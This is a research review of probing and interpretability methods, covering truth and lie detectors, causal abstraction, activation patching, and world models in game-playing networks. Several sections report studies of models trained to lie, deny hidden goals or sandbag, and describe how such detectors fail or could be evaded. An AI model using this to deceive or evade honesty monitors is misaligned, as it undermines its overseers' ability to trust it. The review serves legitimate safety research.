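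In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why such a direction would form. If true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones, a model can predict the next words better by tracking whether the text so far is true. The researchers trained a one-layer language model on data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later began to separate true from false along a direction, which further reduced its prediction error.

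### Models that make mistakes for Bob

A probe for latent knowledge has to work when the model's answer is wrong, and ordinary true and false statements don't test this. To test it, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, so that each model answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the arithmetic set, for example, the correct response to a "Bob" prompt is replaced by one that is "True" only if the first digit of the sum is one too high, so the model is trained to answer "True" to 23 + 45 = 78 and "False" to 23 + 45 = 68.

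The main test copies the situation of someone who can check a model's answers only on easy questions. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. On average these were 0.53 and 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap, although its training data contained no hard questions and no prompts with Bob in them. Without the change in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%. Difference-of-means probes did nearly as well as the best method on the harder test. Contrast-consistent search,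 which needs almost no labels, recovered 54% when trained on the same easy questions and 15% when trained on all of them.

Probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer whoever was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose using the earliest layer at which a probe achieves at least 95% of its best performance above chance on the training distribution. A user can apply this rule without knowing when the model is wrong.

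This is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. But the models were small by current standards, and the researchers had made them unreliable by fine-tuning only a small set of added weights. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%. A model whose whole training had rewarded wrong answers might keep less of the truth in an easily readable form.

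### Truth or the expected answer?

The Alice prompts leave an ambiguity that Mallen and colleagues noticed themselves. With Alice in the prompt, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn either. Jayabahu examines this in a game where the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit is also the answer the game requires. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so for any probe fitted on allies

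AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it lied to every rival. At the final layer, a probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, because it tracked the answer the model was required to give (AUROC 0.994). A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so they still encoded it.

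The remedy requires labelled examples of the model lying, which nobody has for a model that has not yet been caught. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the bit, the probe may have detected a leftover copy of it. Simple copying is unlikely in a variant where an instructed model must work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, because there the second kind of probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. However, reward training never produced a model that lied selectively in that variant.

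Refitting a probe for every condition can produce a similar illusion. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each wording. On rival trials, these probes' AUROCs for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some wordings had made the model conceal the bit. But a single probe, fitted under another wording and left unchanged, scored at least 0.875 under all 14. For the wording with the largest gap, both probes were perfectly accurate on allies, but on rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. A probe that performs well when the model is truthful may therefore fail when the model deceives.

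### Detectors under role-play

People often ask a model to play a character, and the character may sincerely assert falsehoods. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models. In half of the replies, the model played one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives as an ordinary assistant. A flat-earther's reply is not a clear case of deception, but it can mislead a user as badly as a clear lie.

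Most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested did well at first, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false reply followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true reply followed the standard assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both replies after the same character prompt.

They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience. A prompt might ask for 7 + 6 and require the answer in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks the rule, while the wrong reply, "[11]", follows it. The table gives the AUROCs of several probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

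| What the probe learned to separate | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive answers, read at the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
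| Similar statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include yes-or-no questions where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. Both answers appear in the data, labelled by whether they are factually correct, so the answer that obeys the prompt is always false, even though the model is much more likely to give it. The probe's success on a test of obedience is therefore unsurprising. Its results on the characters are more informative because the training data contained no characters.

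Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and on two similar tests, one for likely text and one for a character's private beliefs. But when both replies followed the same character prompt, its AUROC was 0.171, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

These failures could also mean that the model had come to accept the character's beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested for this with truth probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's data. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and tested statements that are false but that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

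Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character made it adopt the character's identity 98% of the time but raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. A more thorough method raised them by 0.12. It trains the model on a written description of the character's voice and worldview and on the model's own reflections in character. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning on harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. It raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28.

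Ordinary role-play thus seems to change a model's output much more than its representation of truth, which suggests that the probes von Klinski and colleagues tested failed because of the data they were trained on. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related to truth, such as how coherent or likely a statement is. They also presented the statements as the user's words instead of having the model produce them. If deeper training changes what a model accepts as true, even an ideal probe for its beliefs will stop flagging the falsehoods the model has accepted.

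### Two identical denials

Some lies are about the model's own knowledge and can't be detected from the text alone. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest replies from four models, includes cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that probes that are nearly perfect on data like their training set can do worse than chance on such lies. One of the benchmark's probes for Llama 3.3 70B, trained on statements that follow honest or dishonest instructions, had an AUROC of 0.12 on these denials.

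Al Zami and colleagues first tried a direction computed from role-play. They subtracted the model's average activations in honest roles from its average in deceptive ones, which included characters who deny knowing things they know. This direction ranked the lies better, but mostly because it responded to the wording of the replies. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. To remove this clue, the researchers kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama had given 78 of these dishonestly and 112 honestly. On these replies, the role-play directions did no better than random directions.

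They then built a direction from the difference in average activations between questions a model can answer and questions it can't. Claude Opus, an AI assistant, wrote 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. They put the same denial after every question, so the difference can't come from the wording of the reply. The direction separated true denials from identical false ones on two of the four models, only narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. Part of the signal could still come from the questions, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

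A detector that is good at ranking lies above honest answers may still miss too many lies to be usable. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, using cutoffs that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, and each detector caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

### Recording the belief before applying pressure

The failures so far involve narrow training data, so broader data might fix them. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, each labelled by whether the final reply knowingly contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. Many are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. The probes they trained on these transcripts range from averages of linear probes to a small transformer (the type of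 network behind most language models) that reads six layers and many words at once.

One test asks whether these probes also detect lies that no reader could identify from the transcript:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice exam question ten times with no pressure. The researchers keep the question only if all ten answers are the same, and treat that answer as the model's belief.
2. They ask again with a hint, presented as an answer key, that presses the model to choose a different answer. They repeat this up to 16 times, until they have both a reply that keeps to the belief and one that abandons it.
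3. They remove the model's reasoning and add a question, such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" The probe reads the activations once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and the difference is its score.

The transformer probe came close to a perfect AUROC on Qwen3.5-9B and the larger models in that family, with 197 to 601 questions per model. It had not trained on cases of this kind, so the result is strong evidence that broad data help. Still, the probe might be detecting that an answer came from the key, because every answer in this test that departs from the model's belief comes from the key.

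The researchers also compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as replies to the added question. On the larger Qwen models, this simple measure did about as well as the probe. On three other models, including the small Qwen3.5-2B, the probe did better.

The pattern was similar for eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The transformer probe distinguished these denials from honest denials of other goals with a median AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.913 for the model's own probabilities. The probe's lowest AUROC was 0.63, on a model trained to fail at maths on purpose. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, so Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model may not believe it has the goal until it sees itself act on it.

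None of these experiments trained a model to evade a probe, and training a model against a probe can make the probe's readings unreliable.

### Do activations reveal more than outputs?

If a model's own probabilities can match a carefully trained probe, it is fair to ask how much the activations add. Many studies report only how well a probe works alone, or compare it with a weak alternative. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built the strongest detector they could without activations. It used the prompt, the answer and its format, the probabilities of the words, and the agreement among repeated answers. They then measured

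gain = AUROC(this detector plus activations) − AUROC(this detector alone).

In one task, two models had to recall the standard identifier of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task was multiple choice.

| Task and model | Without activations | Activations alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
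| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The AUROC of 0.944 is lower than the 0.983 that the identifier alone gives. The activations do add something in the multiple-choice task, but less when the comparison is stronger. Llama tends to explain its choices, and when Li and colleagues included these explanations in the first detector's input, the gain from activations dropped from 0.060 to 0.039.

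One reason to expect small gains is that a model need not represent whether its answer is correct. If it has never learned who won an award, it may contain no better answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared classifiers that see only the question with probes that read the activations just before the model begins to answer. For Qwen3-1.7B on Kazei's own benchmark, the activations improved predictions of whether the answer would be right by about 3 percentage points at most. They helped more in predicting whether the model would refuse rather than give a wrong answer, adding 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations must encode the refusal by the time it starts to write.

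In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, activations improved predictions of correctness by 25 points on one set of trivia questions and 21 on another. The larger Qwen3-4B gained only about 6 points on the first set, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei notes that Meta trains its Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may lead them to represent the limits of their knowledge. But a classifier that uses only the question is a weaker baseline than the one Li and colleagues built, and some of Llama's advantage might disappear if the baseline also used Llama's output.

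There is also evidence for hidden knowledge. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a language model's activations for a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model did in its text, especially less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The labels may explain part of the improvement, since they could correct a consistent bias in the text answers. But for some statistics, the method was more accurate than the text answers even without any labels for them.

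Most of these comparisons involve ordinary mistakes, where nothing pushes the output away from what the model represents. Activations had a much clearer advantage when Gemma-2-9b was prompted to conceal its answers, or when models were fine-tuned to make mistakes for Bob. Tests on ordinary mistakes may therefore underestimate how useful a probe would be on a model that conceals what it knows.

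## Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe's accuracy can be misleading because the network may never use the information the probe reads, or because the probe may be computing the answer itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a network's activations preserve everything in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

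### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can simply memorise. In their main example, a probe reads a language model's activations for each word in a sentence and assigns the word one of 45 grammatical categories, such as singular noun. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random category and keep it fixed, so that "dog" might always belong to category 12. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculate

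selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe's tiny advantage on the real task may come from its much greater capacity to memorise. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4), perhaps because each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

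*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task a poor comparison for real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on control tasks dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised network, so the score depends on the network as well as the probe.

A control is more informative if it preserves the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict from a model's internal states whether the model will succeed. Because success rates differ between positions, a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1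 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position. But even a very selective probe may detect information the network doesn't use.

### Removing the information

If a network uses a property, it should do worse when that property is removed. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted from the activations the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. The repetition matters because the same information may lie along several directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise warns that deleting a single direction does not test whether a network needs a property.

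Deleting anything can do damage, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT originally predicted about 94% of words correctly in this test. The table gives its accuracy after each deletion, in percent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT without the property | BERT without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
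| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could usually tell where phrases began, but BERT did no worse without this information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task. In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, deleting the information about phrase starts reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions reduced it to 57.5%. An erasure test can therefore show only that a network doesn't need a property at the layer and for the task tested.

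A large drop can be misleading too, because the deletion may remove other features that vary with the property. To check this, the researchers gave BERT the deleted property as an extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% when the deleted property was detailed part of speech, but only to 73.8% when it was the grammatical relations between words. Deleting those relations had removed 738 of the layer's 768 directions, so it had also destroyed other information.

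### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Erasure can show that a network depends on some information, but not how the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use a more demanding test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The researcher writes a high-level model, a short algorithm that might describe the network's computation, then checks whether the network still behaves like the algorithm after making the same change to both.

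Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm C first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The researcher suspects that the network N stores S at a location L. Take two inputs, a and a′. Write C[S←a′](a) for the algorithm's output on a when S has the value it would have on a′. Write N[L←a′](a) for the network's output on a after the researcher replaces the activations at L with those from a run on a′. This is activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. The hypothesis about L is correct if

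C[S←a′](a) = N[L←a′](a) for all inputs a and a′.

With a = (1, 2, 3) and a′ = (4, 5, 6), the algorithm normally outputs 6. If S comes from a′, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should output 12 as well.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds correctly but fails this test. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x + y, h₂ = x + y + z, h₃ = z.

The network outputs h₂. A probe can read x + y perfectly from h₁, but swapping h₁ changes it from 3 to 9 and leaves the output at 6 instead of the algorithm's 12. Swapping h₂ gives 15, which is also wrong. If the network output h₁ + h₃ instead, swapping h₁ would give the correct 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping h₃ would give 3 + 6 = 9, which is what the algorithm outputs when only z comes from a′.

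The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when the condition holds for every variable and each variable has a separate part of the network. The parts must be separate because agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output.

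Geiger and colleagues compared swaps with probes on a version of BERT trained to classify the logical relation between two sentences. Probes could read the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, and correcting for control tasks hardly changed this result. But swaps showed that the model used the information at only a few of these locations.

If a network spreads one variable over many units, swapping individual units will miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this with distributed alignment search, which finds the directions to swap by adjusting them until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. This flexibility also makes it easier to find a match that has little to do with how the network normally works.

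### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network that just copies its input x. Its three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. h₁ has no effect on the output. h₂ could affect it but is always 0, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

Now we patch a run where x = 1 with a run where x = 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs, but moving along it also changes h₂. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction seems to carry x, but the patch works by switching on h₂, which the network never uses.

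Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention Mary and John and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They tested one of the model's processing blocks that earlier research had found to be unimportant for this task. Patching along the best direction in that block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. This is good evidence that the search can create an effect rather than discover one.

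Makelov and colleagues had more success in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. Patching a direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a similar removal, so it usually reversed the model's choice. They recommend searching there, because information cannot bypass a patch at that point, and also checking a direction's role by other means.

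Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the removal test also rejects good directions. In the copying network, h₃ does carry x, but removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this gives 1.8 instead of 5. The 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5, but the illusory direction, treated the same way, also gives 5, so the removal test can't distinguish the two in this small network.

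Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to count as a discovery, since the patch made the model switch names in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one choice, so a single component can matter without reversing that choice. The two groups disagree more deeply about which parts of a network are real units. With a different choice of coordinates, the illusory direction in the copying network becomes the one that carries x. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the blocks of a real model do different jobs, so mixing them would make explanations less principled.

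### When any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search normally uses linear maps to translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, every algorithm for a task can be matched to every network that solves it. The proof makes some technical assumptions, mainly that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that its activations can be set to produce any output. An unrestricted map can recover the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce new activations that make the network give that answer.

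Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on language models, using the same kind of sentences about two names. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For a model with 410 million weights, the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely but sometimes exceeded it.

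The flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from their training data. Ordinary held-out examples would not have revealed this problem. Testing a map on a different kind of input is therefore a useful safeguard, though passing the test does not prove that the network uses the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the feature is linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But that may be because researchers have mostly looked for linear variables, and small networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. If linearity is in doubt, nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map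 to allow.

### Several explanations that all pass

Even without flexible maps, a network can match several algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for "only the first" and "only the second" separately. One network had two hidden layers of three units, so the researchers could test every group of units. They tried two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, each in several different places.

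The researchers also tried the reverse order, first looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting them. This did not help, because they found many such parts, each with several valid interpretations. These networks are far smaller than any language model, and the experiments don't show how often the problem occurs in larger networks.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a network. That is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what the network believes, because the algorithms use different intermediate representations. For example, only one of the two ways of computing XOR represents whether both inputs are 1. Méloux and colleagues also discuss using stricter criteria and requiring several kinds of evidence.

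Work from 2026 mostly accepts the problem. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, for example that a patch does not activate a dormant circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes using identifiability theory, the study of when evidence determines a unique answer, to work out whether different methods should find equivalent features. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient, and argues that its all-or-nothing definition makes partial explanations hard to compare. Stating assumptions would make weak claims easier to spot, but it wouldn't show which of two explanations is right when both match the network perfectly.

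### Four criteria for a belief

Since no single test is enough, Herrmann and Levinstein propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that an internal representation should meet four criteria before anyone calls it a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model is in a position to know.
- **Coherence:** it treats logically related statements consistently.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
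- **Use:** the model's behaviour depends on it.

A probe that is accurate on known facts may still fail elsewhere, and many structures other than beliefs may be roughly coherent. Uniformity helps with both problems, because a representation that works the same way everywhere would let researchers read a model's beliefs in areas where they have no labels. Uniformity comes in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall in the middle. They acknowledge that some philosophical accounts of belief do not require internal representations.

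Marks and Tegmark's probe uses the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements. It is accurate on simple facts, but its coherence depends on the model. The smaller LLaMA-2 model represents "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in opposite ways, so a probe fitted to the first kind would tend to classify both "7 is larger than 3" and "7 is smaller than 3" as true. The largest model does not have this problem. The probe's uniformity is doubtful because a probe trained on similar statements failed von Klinski and colleagues' obedience test.

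Marks and Tegmark made a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting its activations along such directions, which is some evidence that the model uses them. But the copying network shows that a shift can also work through a path the model doesn't normally use. A more convincing test would swap only the truth component between "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in Peru", then ask the model several questions that depend on where Tokyo is. If the model used this component as a belief, its answers should change together.

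## World models and plans found inside trained agents

Board games are well suited to testing whether a network's answers change together when one represented fact changes. Researchers can compute the true position after every move, and the rules determine exactly how altering one square changes the legal moves. The clearest world models and plans found inside networks so far have therefore come from games.

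### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. It never saw a board or the rules, and each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

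Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or more on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%, so the network seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to predict the disc's colour. Suppose an activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so a linear probe can't use this activation to tell black from white. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "yours" were right about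 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for colours.

To test whether the network uses this board, both teams edited the activations so that one disc appeared to have changed, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations repeatedly until their probe reported the new board. Nanda and colleagues simply added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table gives the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed:

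| Change to the board | No edit | Repeated adjustment | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board, because one disc can affect the legality of several moves and the predictions changed accordingly. Li and colleagues' method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

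The network's internal board does not explain all of its behavior. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the internal board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network probably uses both methods at once.

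In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. All of them learned the layout of the board, as Othello-GPT did, and their features were very similar.

### Looking ahead in chess

A world model used for planning must represent what could happen next as well as the present board. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines a network with a separate program that searches through possible moves, but the researchers studied the network alone. It chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It could play this well by applying rules of thumb to the current position or by working out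 later moves internally.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela Chess Zero on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White delivers checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the rook won't get there until White's next turn.

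Jenner and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. They chose alterations that changed the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

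The researchers also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. A transformer passes information between squares through attention, which assigns a weight to each pair. One attention unit in a late layer often links the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that weight, one of about 1.5 million, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple probe could decode the third move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from an untrained one.

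The probe result alone would be weak evidence, but the three results together are good evidence of look-ahead. They cover only unusually tactical positions that the network solves, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that it does compare them and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

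A network can also find the right plan and not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the chess network's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have chosen at each stage. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead was working in these puzzles too, since future moves affected the output and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

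Most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the last layers favour safe play. When they shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The shift also helped with some puzzles that no layer had originally solved, so it does more than recover lost solutions. On the puzzles with lost solutions, someone who had correctly read the plan in the middle layers would still have mispredicted the unmodified network's move.

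### A plan drawn on the board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The best-understood Sokoban agents learned from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game or a planning program. They have three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, which are grids the same shape as the board. Agents of this kind solve more levels when given extra time to compute before moving, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it.

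Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either answer could be "never". Probes given only the 32 numbers stored for a square did much better than probes given the visible board. When drawn as arrows, the first group's predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

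As the agent computes, it extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes abandons a short route that turns out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded routes became steadily better predictions of what it later did. The agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same time in training as the representations of the routes appeared.

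Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction pointing along the long route to its first square. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, in percent:

| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random directions | Box's route | Random directions |
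|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
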